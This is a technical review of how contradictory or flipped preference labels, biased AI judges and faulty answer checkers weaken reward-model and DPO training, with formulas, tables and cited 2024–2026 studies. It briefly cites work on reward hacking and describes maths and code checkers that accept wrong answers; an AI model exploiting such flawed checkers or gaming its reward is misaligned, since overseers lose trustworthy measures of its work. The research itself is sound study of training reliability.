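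Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested for the same kind of contradiction using prices. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay at most $400 for a nonstop flight and $300 for one with a stop. If both tickets start at the same price, the nonstop should remain the better choice until its price rises by $100. If the model answers $160 when asked directly for that increase, its valuations contradict each other.

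The team asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 300 questions about flights, apartments and hotels, repeating each question 15 times. They then tested whether a utility function, which gives each item one dollar value, could reproduce the average answers. For all six models, they rejected the hypothesis that such functions existed across the nine groups of questions. The best-fitting values missed by 2 to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and by 19 to 45% for hotels. Depending on the model, in 2 to 12.5% of comparisons the model clearly favoured opposite offers under the two ways of asking.

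Training a reward model likewise relies on the assumption that one number per response can account for every verdict. The audit gives only an indirect reason to doubt this for AI judges, because none of its questions involved comparing chatbot responses. It also had no human participants, and people too are known to give different valuations when a question changes form.

### What repeated judging can remove

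Ford and colleagues split each answer into three parts: the value that the best-fitting utility function implies, a discrepancy that persists across runs, and a random error that averages to zero. Averaging over more runs reduces only the random error.

The same split determines how much a majority vote helps. Suppose an AI judge reverses the correct label with probability 25%, and the developer takes the majority of three runs. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong when two or three runs are wrong:

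3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³ = 0.156

With nine runs, at least five must be wrong for the majority label to be wrong, and the probability of that falls to 4.9%. If instead a bias, such as a dislike of blunt responses, makes the judge wrong on the same quarter of pairs in every run, all nine runs give the same wrong labels on those pairs. The middle row of the table combines both kinds of error, with the judge always wrong on 10% of pairs and independently wrong one time in six on the rest.

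| Source of the 25% flip rate | One run | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 25% | 15.6% | 4.9% |
| Mixture | 25% | 16.7% | 10.8% |
| Bias that repeats | 25% | 25% | 25% |

Real judges improve more slowly as runs are added than the top row suggests, even when their errors are random, because the errors cluster on a few pairs. In Yagubyan's data, a single run matched the majority of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. Three runs would have raised this to about 95% if every pair had been equally unstable, but they raised it to only 90%, and reaching 95% took 11 runs. On the least stable pairs, even 50 runs were not enough. Many of those pairs may be ties, which have no correct label.

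Using several different models looks like a way round the repeated biases, and it would be one if the models had different biases. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and Kohli counted a model as wrong when it departed from their majority. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

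effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between the errors of two judges. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never take the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The panel was right on 72% of items, about as often as its best member, while independent judges with the same individual records would have reached about 94%.

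Some of these errors are debatable because Kohli deliberately included items on which the human annotators disagreed. But the panel was also worth about two votes on a set of chatbot preference pairs. Lukassen and colleagues likewise found that different judges tend to change their verdicts on the same prompts. This overlap also limits how much a panel of AI judges can help a developer clean human labels.

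A repeated bias probably does more harm than random noise of a similar size. Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* by training a small model to predict a simulated person's ratings from the scores of ten AI judges. Random noise in the training ratings hurt the model's predictions less than ratings that were consistently high or low, or that avoided both ends of the scale.

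### Judging by written principles

Developers can also have an AI choose the response that better fits a written principle or a document of principles. Anthropic's constitutional AI is the best-known example. The resulting labels are only as consistent as the principles.

For the man whose father has cancer, "be direct" favours the blunt response and "be kind" favours the tactful one. If the developer picks one of these principles at random for each label, half the labels will favour each response, even if the judge applies both principles perfectly, and a reward model will learn a margin of zero between the two responses. If the judge instead sees both principles together, it must decide which matters more, and it may decide differently for a kidney stone than for cancer.

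Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such conflicts in OpenAI's published model specification, which describes how the company's models should behave. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set two legitimate values against each other and compared how twelve models responded. Some requests had no response that satisfied every principle. For example, when a user asked for information that had research uses but could also be dangerous, helping broke the safety rules, while refusing broke the instruction to "assume best intentions".

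Three AI judges, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then checked 5,000 responses from OpenAI's models against the full specification. Any two judges agreed 68 to 77% of the time, no more often than human annotators agree on ordinary preference pairs. Claude objected to 48% of the responses and the others to about 36%. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 approved because the curriculum contained nothing false, but Claude objected because leaving out two established theories made it inaccurate. The specification required factual accuracy but allowed both readings, so a developer using these judges to label training data would get opposite labels from the same rule.

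Zhang, Sleight and colleagues also found that all five OpenAI models failed the check on 9.7% of the requests where their responses differed most, compared with 0.7% where they differed least. They take this as a sign of faults in the specification. But models could also fail on difficult requests when their rules are perfectly consistent, so the worked examples are stronger evidence than the percentages. *Mind the Gap* (2026) concludes that annotators and training algorithms end up settling conflicts between the principles, with a lot of discretion over which response wins.

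### Recording a probability instead of a verdict

A verdict of "A" looks the same whether the choice was obvious or the judge was close to choosing B. A soft label keeps the difference by recording a probability, such as 0.75 for A. In the Bradley-Terry loss it acts as three quarters of a label for A and one quarter of a label for B:

loss = −0.75 ln σ(margin) − 0.25 ln σ(−margin)

The loss is lowest at a margin of ln 3, or about 1.1, the same as for a hundred verdicts that split 75 to 25. Unlike a single verdict, one soft label is enough to set a finite margin.

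A developer can estimate the probability by running the judge many times and counting its answers. It takes less computation to read the probabilities that the judge assigns to "A" and "B" as its next token, before it writes anything. This fails if the judge would have started with some other word. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, found that three Qwen3 judges would have started with another word on 12 to 49% of pairs. When forced to answer immediately on those pairs, the judges just picked whichever response came first.

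Typed decision models avoid the problem by returning a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Lukassen and colleagues tested whether eight of them were calibrated as judges, meaning that verdicts given with 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. On the pairs built from user questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy ranged from 7 points for the best models to 25 for the worst, Solar Decide, which was 90% confident on average and right 67% of the time. A reward model trained to match a 90% label would learn a margin of 2.2, but 67% accuracy justifies only 0.7.

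Even a well-calibrated judge can be biased. In most of the tests, irrelevant changes to the prompt mainly reversed verdicts that the model was already unsure of. They reversed 30% of verdicts with confidence below 60%, but only 3% of those with confidence above 90%. The exception was emotional tone. When the better response was rewritten in an emotional tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, although the rewriting may also have made the response less clear. Bias can also shift a soft label without reversing the verdict. For several kinds of change, including swapping the responses and adding a fake citation, this happened on about a fifth of prompts, with the typical model's probability moving by more than 10 points.

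Order bias is easier to fix. If a judge gives a response 0.8 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the developer can record the average, 0.65, so that neither position has an advantage.

Calibration in these tests means agreement with one reference label per pair. A soft label of 0.6 that passes such a test shows how likely the judge is to match that reference, not necessarily that four people in ten would prefer the other response. To find out how people would split, a developer has to compare the judge's probabilities with the votes of many people on the same pair.

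## Why do contradictory labels weaken what a model learns?

A reward model learns a margin that matches the split in its labels, and contradictory labels bring that split closer to even. If errors reduce a 90% majority for the tactful response to 74%, the model learns a margin less than half as large, an effect called shrinkage.

### How flips reduce the margin

Return to the man whose father has cancer. Suppose that a share p of annotators would choose the tactful response if nobody ever made a slip, and that a slip reverses each choice with probability ε, the flip rate. A label can then favour the tactful response for two reasons. Either the annotator chose that response and made no slip, which has probability (1 − ε)p, or the annotator chose the blunt response and a slip reversed the choice, which has probability ε(1 − p). The share of labels that favour the tactful response is therefore

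q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

With p = 0.9 and ε = 0.2, q is 0.72 + 0.02, or 0.74. The Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when the reward model's probability for the tactful response equals that response's share of the labels, so

learned margin = ln(q / (1 − q))

This margin is 1.05, compared with 2.20 for error-free labels. At ε = 0.4 it falls to 0.32, and at ε = 0.5 it is zero because the labels split evenly.

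| True preference | Margin, no flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.40 |
| 100% | no limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.41 |

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula for q gives

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

so flips shrink the distance from an even split by a factor of exactly 1 − 2ε. Close to an even split, the margin is roughly four times this distance, which means that the margin of a weak preference shrinks by about the same factor. A flip rate of 20% leaves a 60% preference with about 60% of its margin.

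Strong preferences lose a larger share. The same flip rate leaves a 99% preference with only 29% of its margin. Even if every annotator prefers the tactful response, a share ε of the labels will favour the blunt one, so no margin can exceed

ceiling = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

At a flip rate of 10%, the margin cannot exceed 2.20, even for a unanimous preference. A 90% preference with no flips has that same margin, and its labels look identical to those of a unanimous preference with 10% flipped. Even rare flips reduce the margin a lot when a preference is nearly universal. If 99.9% of people would reject a response that helps someone poison a colleague, the true margin is 6.9, and a flip rate of 1% reduces it to 4.5.

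Economists worked out the same effect for surveys, where an interviewer may tick the wrong box. Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*, showed that if errors are unrelated to a person's characteristics, the effect of a characteristic on the recorded answer is its true effect multiplied by one minus the sum of two error rates, the rate at which a yes is recorded as a no and the rate at which a no is recorded as a yes. When both rates equal ε, the multiplier is 1 − 2ε. Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, caution that this scaling holds for probabilities but may not hold for the coefficients of a fitted model. Margins behave like the coefficients, so they shrink by different amounts in different rows of the table.

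### Slips, hesitation and honest minorities

Some sources of contradiction don't impose a ceiling. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) divides every margin by a number called the temperature to simulate annotators who become less sensitive to differences in quality. Doubling the temperature halves every margin, so a 90% preference becomes a 75% preference. Im and Li use the same formula for uncertain preferences.

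Flipping about 19% of labels at random would also reduce a 90% preference to 75%. But a 99% preference would keep a margin of 2.3 at the doubled temperature and only 1.4 with the flips. Flips weaken the strong preference more because a labeler can click the wrong button on any pair, whereas one who finds it hard to compare two responses will still usually get the obvious cases right.

Some contradictory labels cause no shrinkage, such as the one in ten that favours the blunt response when the true preference for the other response is 90%. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used 300,000 labels drawn from the Bradley-Terry model itself, and 33.6% of them differed from the labels a noiseless judge would have given. The scaling trend predicted by the paper's theory still appeared, though slightly less cleanly. The paper suggests that averaging out this kind of noise takes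 more comparisons.

Collecting more labels does not remove the shrinkage that flipped labels cause. With a million labels on the medical pair and a flip rate of 20%, the margin would still settle very close to 1.05.

Flips also slow learning. A flip rate of ε multiplies the majority's lead by 1 − 2ε, while the random error in the measured split shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. A developer therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels to identify the majority preference with the same confidence, which is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20% and 25 times as many at 40%. Chowdhury and colleagues and Im and Li both derive this rate in their analyses of preference training, though their results concern how many labels are enough to learn well, not the size of the margin.

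### Why training stops short

The ceiling is easiest to understand by following the margin during training. Take a pair with one correct answer, such as two responses to a question about whether antibiotics cure a cold, and let m be the current margin in favour of the correct response. A correct label pushes m up with strength σ(−m), the probability that the reward model still gives to the opposite verdict. A flipped label pushes m down with strength σ(m), which is 1 − σ(−m). The average push is

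(1 − ε)σ(−m) − ε(1 − σ(−m)) = σ(−m) − ε

At a margin of zero, the push equals (1 − 2ε)/2, so a flip rate of 20% lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3. At a margin of 1, it has fallen to 0.07, compared with 0.27 for error-free labels, and at 1.39 it reaches zero. At that point, each correct label pushes with a strength of 0.2 and each flipped label with 0.8, so one flipped label cancels four correct ones. Flipped labels push harder as the model learns because it assigns them lower probabilities.

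The formula also shows that if a developer stops training after the first few steps, the margin is about 1 − 2ε times what it would have been without flips, even though it is still far below the ceiling.

Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same expression for conservative DPO, a variant of DPO that assumes each label has a probability ε of being wrong. Recording each correct label as an 80% soft label therefore has the same average effect as flipping a fifth of the labels. Other losses reverse the shrinkage by correcting for the flip rate.

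### What a smaller margin does to behaviour

If preference training works ideally, the trained model's odds of writing one response rather than another are the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(margin / β). The table applies this formula to a 90% preference for the tactful response. The last column is for a reference model that would write the tactful response only once in a thousand times.

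| Flip rate | Margin | Tactful, β = 1, even start | Tactful, β = 0.1, even start | Tactful, β = 0.1, start at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.20 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 1.05 | 74% | over 99.9% | 97% |
| 40% | 0.32 | 58% | 96% | 2.5% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the split in the labels, including the flipped ones. At β = 0.1, most of the damage disappears if the reference model had no strong habit. Shrinkage matters most where training has to overcome a strong habit of the reference model, so a developer who looked only at the middle columns might wrongly conclude that flips are harmless.

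Lowering β has the same effect on the ideal model as multiplying every score by a constant. If all preferences were equally strong and equally noisy, this would undo the shrinkage completely. With a flip rate of 20% and preferences of 90%, for example, multiplying the scores by 2.1 restores the original margins. But the multiplier depends on the strength of the preference, and is about 1.7 for a 60% preference and 3.4 for a 99% one. When preferences differ in strength, a single constant is exact only if the noise shrinks every margin by the same factor, as hesitation modeled by a temperature does. A developer who knows the flip rate ε can instead recover each original preference p from the observed preference q, using p = (q − ε)/(1 − 2ε), and recompute the margin.

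### When some labels are noisier than others

Suppose annotators care equally about two qualities. In pairs that differ only in whether the response is honest about the chance of a cure, 90% would choose the honest one. In pairs that differ only in layout, 90% would choose the tidier one. Annotators without medical training often misjudge which response is honest, so 35% of those labels are flipped, while anyone can see the layout and only 5% of those are. The learned margins are

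honesty: ln(0.62 / 0.38) = 0.49

layout: ln(0.86 / 0.14) = 1.82

Layout now counts for nearly four times as much as honesty. If the reward model adds the two together, as a simple one would, its error shows up when they conflict. An honest, untidy response and a tidy one that promises too much should score equally, but the honest one scores 1.33 lower. If both responses were equally likely before training, the ideal model writes the honest one 21% of the time at β = 1 and about two times in a million at β = 0.1.

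Multiplying every score by the same number cannot fix this, because the ratio stays the same. A lower β makes the model's preference for layout more extreme.

The reward model would learn the same margins if labelers made no mistakes but disagreed about the value of honesty. If 38% of people sincerely wanted a more hopeful answer, the labels would again split 62 to 38. The margin of 0.49 would then accurately summarize what people want, and there would be no lost margin to restore.

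Whether training favours style over substance depends on which of the two has more contradictory labels. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that length and format were among the most common causes of disagreement, so style isn't always the quality people agree about.

Simulations show the difference between equal and unequal noise. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) used a model whose score is a weighted sum of features, so they could compare the learned weights with the true ones. The angle between the two sets of weights measures how badly the model misjudged the relative importance of the features, regardless of the weights' overall scale. The average angle was about 9 degrees with correct labels, 22 degrees with random flips, and 34 degrees when the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference.

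In theory, with enough data, random flips should not change the angle in a symmetrical version of this setup, so the 22 degrees probably come mostly from the limited number of labels. Correcting the loss for the overall flip rate restored some of the lost scale, which reduced the total error in the weights under both kinds of flips. But it left the angles almost unchanged, so it did not restore the balance between features.

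Correcting for errors can increase bias if the correction rests on a false assumption. Meyer and Mittag compared survey answers about food stamps with administrative records. They found that estimators that assumed errors were unrelated to people's characteristics increased the bias in every case where that assumption was false.

### When flips reverse a preference

Flipping labels at the same rate for every pair doesn't change which response should get the higher score, as long as the rate is below one half, because the formula for q then puts q above one half whenever p is. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that scoring the better response in each pair higher is enough for training to raise the average true score of the model's responses above the reference model's. The proof assumes unlimited data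 that covers every possible pair, and it doesn't establish how large the improvement will be.

Experiments with random labels are consistent with this explanation. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on HelpSteer2 after replacing varying shares of the labels with random ones. When half the labels were random, accuracy on two benchmarks was 76% and 63%. It fell to about chance, 53% and 45%, only when every label was random. Accuracy on safety questions held up best, which the paper attributes to a clearer signal in safety preferences. On one of the benchmarks, it stayed above 74% unless every label was random.

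That result is consistent with the finding that strong preferences shrink the most, because accuracy only measures how often the better response has the higher score. A safety preference can lose two thirds of its margin without any drop in accuracy.

Some biases that look one-sided act like uniform flips. If the developer shuffles the positions of the responses, an AI judge that favours whichever comes first will help the better response as often as the worse one. Nishimori and colleagues prove a version of this and suggest that it also covers an annotator who always favours GPT-4's responses over those of an older model. The argument seems weaker in this second case, because a reward model isn't given a response's position but can detect features that distinguish GPT-4's writing, and it may learn to reward them.

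A preference can reverse even when fewer than half the labels on every pair are wrong. In a variant of the earlier example, 95% of annotators would choose honesty and 80% would choose a tidy layout, with the same flip rates of 35% and 5%. The true margins are 2.94 and 1.39, so the reward model should favour honesty when the two conflict. The learned margins are 0.55 and 1.21, so it favours layout instead. Labels on pairs where the two qualities conflict would push the reward model back towards the right order, but a dataset may contain few such pairs. This is why the guarantee needs data that covers every pair.

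Flips that concentrate on one kind of pair can do more damage. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one accurate and one inaccurate response. The accurate response is longer in 900 pairs and shorter in the other 100, where annotators who skim the text choose the longer response every time. Only 10% of the labels are flipped, so the formula predicts only moderate shrinkage. But length now matches all 1,000 labels, while accuracy matches only 900. A reward model can fit the labels perfectly by rewarding length, and it will then choose the inaccurate response whenever the accurate one is shorter.

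Luo and colleagues describe the general form of this problem. If labels are flipped exactly where the true rule and another rule disagree, the labels follow the other rule, and training pulls the model towards it. Their method for correcting flipped labels begins with an ordinary DPO fit, and they acknowledge that the method would stay near the wrong rule if it started there.

Biased AI judges can produce this pattern. If a judge labelling training data made as many errors as the typical judge in Lukassen and colleagues' test of emotional tone, it would flip 58% of the labels on the affected pairs, and a reward model trained on those labels would learn to score the better response lower.

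### When a model memorises the flips

Everything so far assumes that a model averages over its labels. A language model has billions of parameters, and most pairs have a single label, so it could instead learn each label separately. It would then give the chosen response a large margin on every pair it had trained on, including those with flipped labels. Margins would not shrink on the training data. The harm would appear on new pairs, where the model might follow a flipped label it had memorised from a similar pair.

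Pan and colleagues argue that standard training forces reward models to do this. They split the expected loss on an example into two parts:

(1 − flip rate) × loss on the true label + flip rate × loss on wrong labels

They say that minimising the total means fitting the wrong labels too. But the same split also describes averaging, in which the two parts balance at the shrunken margin. Whether a model averages or memorises depends on how much it can store and how many times it sees each example, and the equation includes neither.

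An experiment by Nishimori and colleagues looks much more like memorisation. They trained a small neural network on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with labels that usually favoured the larger digit, and went through the data 100 times. Without added label flips, the network picked the larger digit in 89.8% of new pairs. If it had averaged over its labels, it should have kept most of that accuracy when flips were added. The second row of the table shows the accuracy expected if the network trained without added flips reversed its choice on a share of new pairs equal to the flip rate.

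| Added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new pairs | 80.8% | 73.9% | 66.2% | 58.3% |
| Accuracy if flips carried over in full | 81.8% | 73.9% | 65.9% | 58.0% |

The two rows nearly match. The network seems to have reproduced the errors in its training data at almost their full rate, as it would if it labeled each new pair by copying the label of one similar training pair.

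Language models usually go through preference data only a few times, and when they do, the evidence points more towards averaging. Nishimori and colleagues also ran DPO for a single pass over 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Flipping 40% of the labels reduced the model's win rate against reference responses from 84.5% to 79.6%. This comparison is loose, because win rate measures something different from accuracy and HH-RLHF already contains many contradictory labels. The reward models that Wang and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF are better evidence, because their predictions contradicted about a quarter of their own training labels, so they can't have memorised those labels.

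### When a smaller margin is an advantage

The loss on a single label keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum, so a model that fits each pair in isolation will become far more certain than it should be, even if only 60% of people share the annotator's preference. At an infinite margin, exp(margin / β) is infinite for every β, so no value of β would keep the model close to the reference model.

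Contradictory labels on similar pairs limit how strongly training can favor one response over the other. With a flip rate of 5%, the reward margin between the two responses can reach at most 2.94, so at β = 1 training can multiply the odds between them by at most 19. Conservative DPO imposes a similar limit on purpose. A developer might also deliberately add contradictory labels to weaken a preference that a model should not have.

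However, the limit applies to every preference, including those that should not be limited. A multiplier of 19 is probably more than enough for two responses that differ slightly in tone. But if the reference model would answer a request with dangerous instructions 99% of the time, the same multiplier raises the share of refusals from 1% to only 16%.

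## How much does training suffer when labels are flipped on purpose?

Researchers can measure the damage directly by flipping a chosen share of the labels they treat as correct and training on the result. In most of these experiments, flipping up to 20 or 30 percent of the labels hurts performance only slightly. Performance then falls steeply as the flip rate approaches one half, where the labels contain no information about which response is better.

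### An early test on summaries and dialogue

Gao and colleagues ran their 2024 test on T5-Large, a model with 770 million parameters, which is small by current standards. To get a correct label for every pair, they trained a much larger model on human comparisons and treated its scores as the truth. T5-Large wrote eight responses to each prompt from TL;DR and Anthropic's helpfulness data. The team grouped these into four pairs, and the scoring model labelled each pair, with errors introduced at a set rate. After DPO training, the scoring model compared the trained model's responses with those of the reference model, so a win rate of 50% means that training brought no improvement.

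One study tested three kinds of label noise: random flips, errors that are more likely when two responses are close in quality, and random errors in the score of each response. At the same overall noise rate, all three did similar harm. Below a rate of 30%, adding ten percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% noise, but at 50%, where the labels are random, the win rate fell below one half, so training was worse than no training.

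The formula for the ideal model predicts this acceleration. The scoring model always favours the same response in a pair, so the true preference is unanimous and flips limit the margin to ln((1 − ε)/ε). The team set β to 0.5. At that value, an ideal model that started out writing both responses equally often would write the better one with probability

(1 − ε)² / ((1 − ε)² + ε²)

The formula gives 99% at a flip rate of 10%, 94% at 20%, 84% at 30%, 69% at 40% and 50% at 50%. Each additional ten points of flips lowers the figure by more than the previous ten. The formula doesn't give the win rate, and it can't explain a result below 50%, because an ideal model trained on random labels would stay identical to the reference model. T5-Large probably fitted some of the random labels and drifted away from the reference model in directions unrelated to quality.

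Two common safeguards against fitting noise failed. Raising β, which keeps the model closer to the reference model, made the results worse in some cases. Raising dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, significantly harmed the results. The failure of β makes sense because raising it restrains the effect of every label, so when most labels are correct, it suppresses more useful learning than harmful learning.

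### A guarantee for well-separated preferences

Im and Li worked out how high the flip rate can go before a model starts to rank new pairs wrongly. They considered both random flips and hesitation, and modeled hesitation by dividing every true margin by a temperature. Their error measure, the risk, is the share of new pairs on which the trained model's margin is zero or has the wrong sign.

Their theorem says that the risk stays close to zero until the flip rate nears one half, provided that the preferences are well separated and there are enough labels. The condition on the flip rate has the form

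ε ≤ ½ − C × ((2 + γ) / γ) × √(ln N / N)

where N is the number of labels, γ measures how tightly prompts of the same kind cluster inside the model, and C is a constant that the theorem leaves open. Going from 1,000 labels to 100,000 makes the gap between this limit and one half almost eight times smaller. Without a value for C, though, a developer can't use the formula to decide whether a flip rate of 40% is safe.

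Below the limit, the risk is at most a constant times exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))), where d is the number of dimensions in the model's internal representation of a prompt. With 512 dimensions, the exponential is about 10⁻¹⁵ at γ = 1 but 0.47 at γ = ⅛, where the bound guarantees almost nothing. Im and Li ran simulations over this range, and accuracy fell sooner when the clusters were loose or there were few labels. At a flip rate of exactly one half, the expected risk is 50% regardless of the data.

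The theorem assumes a much simpler task than judging chatbot responses. There are two kinds of prompt, and each calls for one of two single-token answers. The vector that represents a prompt has a fixed length, and its direction scatters around one of two central directions in a pattern similar to a bell curve. Labels are flipped independently, and training stops after a limited number of steps. Im and Li checked the assumption about vectors on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. The vectors' lengths varied by less than 1%, and their average cosine similarity to the centre of their group was 0.96 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). This supports the clustering assumption, but it is little evidence about pairs of long responses that differ in tone, length and accuracy all at once.

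They also trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's persona datasets, which contain statements that someone with a particular trait would or wouldn't agree with. These labels are cleaner than those of HH-RLHF, so the researchers had added nearly all the noise themselves. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in five-point steps and trained with DPO and two other losses, averaging ten runs at each setting.

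The model separated the statements much better for one trait, a willingness to make acausal trades (bargains between agents that cannot communicate), than for another, a desire to remove safety precautions. Accuracy on the first trait also held up over a wider range of flip rates, while accuracy on the second began to fall sooner, in a nearly straight line. Separation also depended on the model. For the trait about safety precautions, the distance between the average vectors of the two groups of statements was 3.3 in Llama-3.2-3B, 5.1 in Llama-3.1-8B and 7.2 in the version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to follow instructions. Models with greater separation were more robust to flips, so a flip rate that one model tolerates may harm another trained on the same data.

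### Why accuracy can look unharmed

Risk and accuracy depend only on the sign of the margin, so shrinking the margin alone does not change them. Suppose everybody prefers the tactful response to the man whose father has cancer, and a reward model must infer this from 100 or 1,000 labels with independent flips. It ranks the pair correctly whenever most of the labels are correct. The table counts an even split as half right.

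| Flip rate | Expected margin | Correct ranking, 100 labels | Correct ranking, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.20 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 1.39 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 0.85 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 40% | 0.41 | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 45% | 0.20 | 84% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |

As the flip rate rises from 10% to 40%, the margin shrinks by four fifths while accuracy barely changes. Collecting more labels delays the fall in accuracy but doesn't restore the margin, so a developer who tests a reward model only for accuracy could miss most of the damage.

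### Reward models trained on noisy labels in 2026

The tests in *Beyond Binary Preferences* show a similar late fall in accuracy once their noise rates are converted to flip rates. The HelpSteer2 labels run from −3 to +3, and each random replacement is equally likely to be any of the seven values. For a pair with a clear winner, a replacement keeps the better response ahead three times in seven, reverses the preference three times in seven and produces a tie one time in seven. Replacing half the labels reverses only about 21% of them and turns another 7% into ties. If a tie counts as half a flip, the equivalent flip rate is half the share of labels replaced.

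| Labels replaced | Equivalent flip rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Safety, RewardBench | Safety, RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84% | 65% | 90% | 87% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80% | 66% | 89% | 84% |
| 50% | 25% | 76% | 63% | 88% | 83% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 82% |
| 100% | 50% | 53% | 45% | 48% | 40% |

How well safety held up on RewardBench depended on the share of random labels. When half the labels were random, the safety score fell only about two points, while the reasoning score fell 18. When three quarters were random, the safety score fell 15 points and the score on ordinary chat questions only seven. Small differences between categories probably mean little, since the reasoning score rose from 62% to 72% when the share of random labels increased from half to three quarters.

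The same paper tested what it calls systematic shift noise, which moves a label one level up or down with equal probability. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 81 and 85% even when every label had moved. But a one-level shift never reverses a preference. At most it erases a slight preference or creates one where there was a tie. The result shows that the method tolerates errors about the strength of a preference, which is a much easier problem than contradictory labels. It also doesn't cover an annotator who always exaggerates, because the shifts went in both directions.

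*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* varied the amount of data as well as the noise. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters learned from 600 to 300,000 of them. For each of 128 new prompts, each small model then picked the response it scored highest from up to 8,192 candidates, and the large model scored that response. Without noise, the best score a small model could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of labels. This curve accounted for about 99% of the variation in the results, and still accounted for 95 to 96% when noise changed 33.6% of the labels.

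That third of the labels did less damage than one might expect, partly because most errors were on pairs with similar scores, where a wrong label matters less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label is wrong 38% of the time when the two scores differ by 0.5, but only 2% of the time when they differ by 4. Reward also grows slowly as labels are added. Even if noise had made the 300,000 labels only as useful as a ninth as many, the curve implies a loss of just 9% of the gain. However, the fits don't show how much the noise reduced reward, because the paper fitted the noisy and noiseless results separately, and two curves can have the same shape at different heights.

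### When automatic checkers give the wrong verdict

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code has a similar problem because the programs that mark answers make mistakes. The model writes a group of answers to each question, a program marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the answers with above-average marks more likely. According to *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), one checker for mathematics accepts answers that are off by one whenever the correct answer is 10,000 or more, because the error it allows grows with the size of the number. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports that the same audit found that four common configurations accepted between 54 and 95% of correct answers written in an equivalent form.

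Gupta and Joshi's synthesis of 58 studies, published in October 2026, describes the strength of the remaining signal as

J = 1 − share of wrong answers accepted − share of correct answers rejected

If both error rates equal ε, J is 1 − 2ε, and flipped labels multiply a majority's lead by the same factor. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested what happens as J passes through zero. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, which started at 12.8% accuracy, on about 10,000 Python problems and ran each setting five times.

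| J | Checker's errors | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | Accepts 20% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of correct ones | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | Rejects 70% of correct answers | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | Accepts 70% of wrong answers | 14.6% |
| 0 | Accepts half of all answers, right or wrong | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | Accepts 60% of wrong answers and 50% of correct ones | 0.2% |

Learning nearly stops at J = 0, just as preference training fails when 50% of labels are flipped. When J was slightly below zero, the model lost almost all of its initial ability. The preference experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Im and Li flipped at most 50% of labels, so they did not test the equivalent of a negative J.

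#### Slow learning or lasting damage

In the table, the gain in accuracy shrank nearly in proportion to J, from 8 points with a perfect checker to 5.8 at J = 0.7 and an average of 2.5 at J = 0.3. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found that moderate noise had much less effect. They trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, and its average score (the share of tests its programs passed, less a penalty for badly formatted answers) rose from 0.49 to 0.89 with a perfect checker. Noise rates of up to 20% lowered the final score by less than one point and a rate of 30% lowered it by about two, but it dropped substantially at rates of 40% and above. The validation set had only 90 problems, and the margin of error at 20% noise still allowed for a loss of nearly three points.

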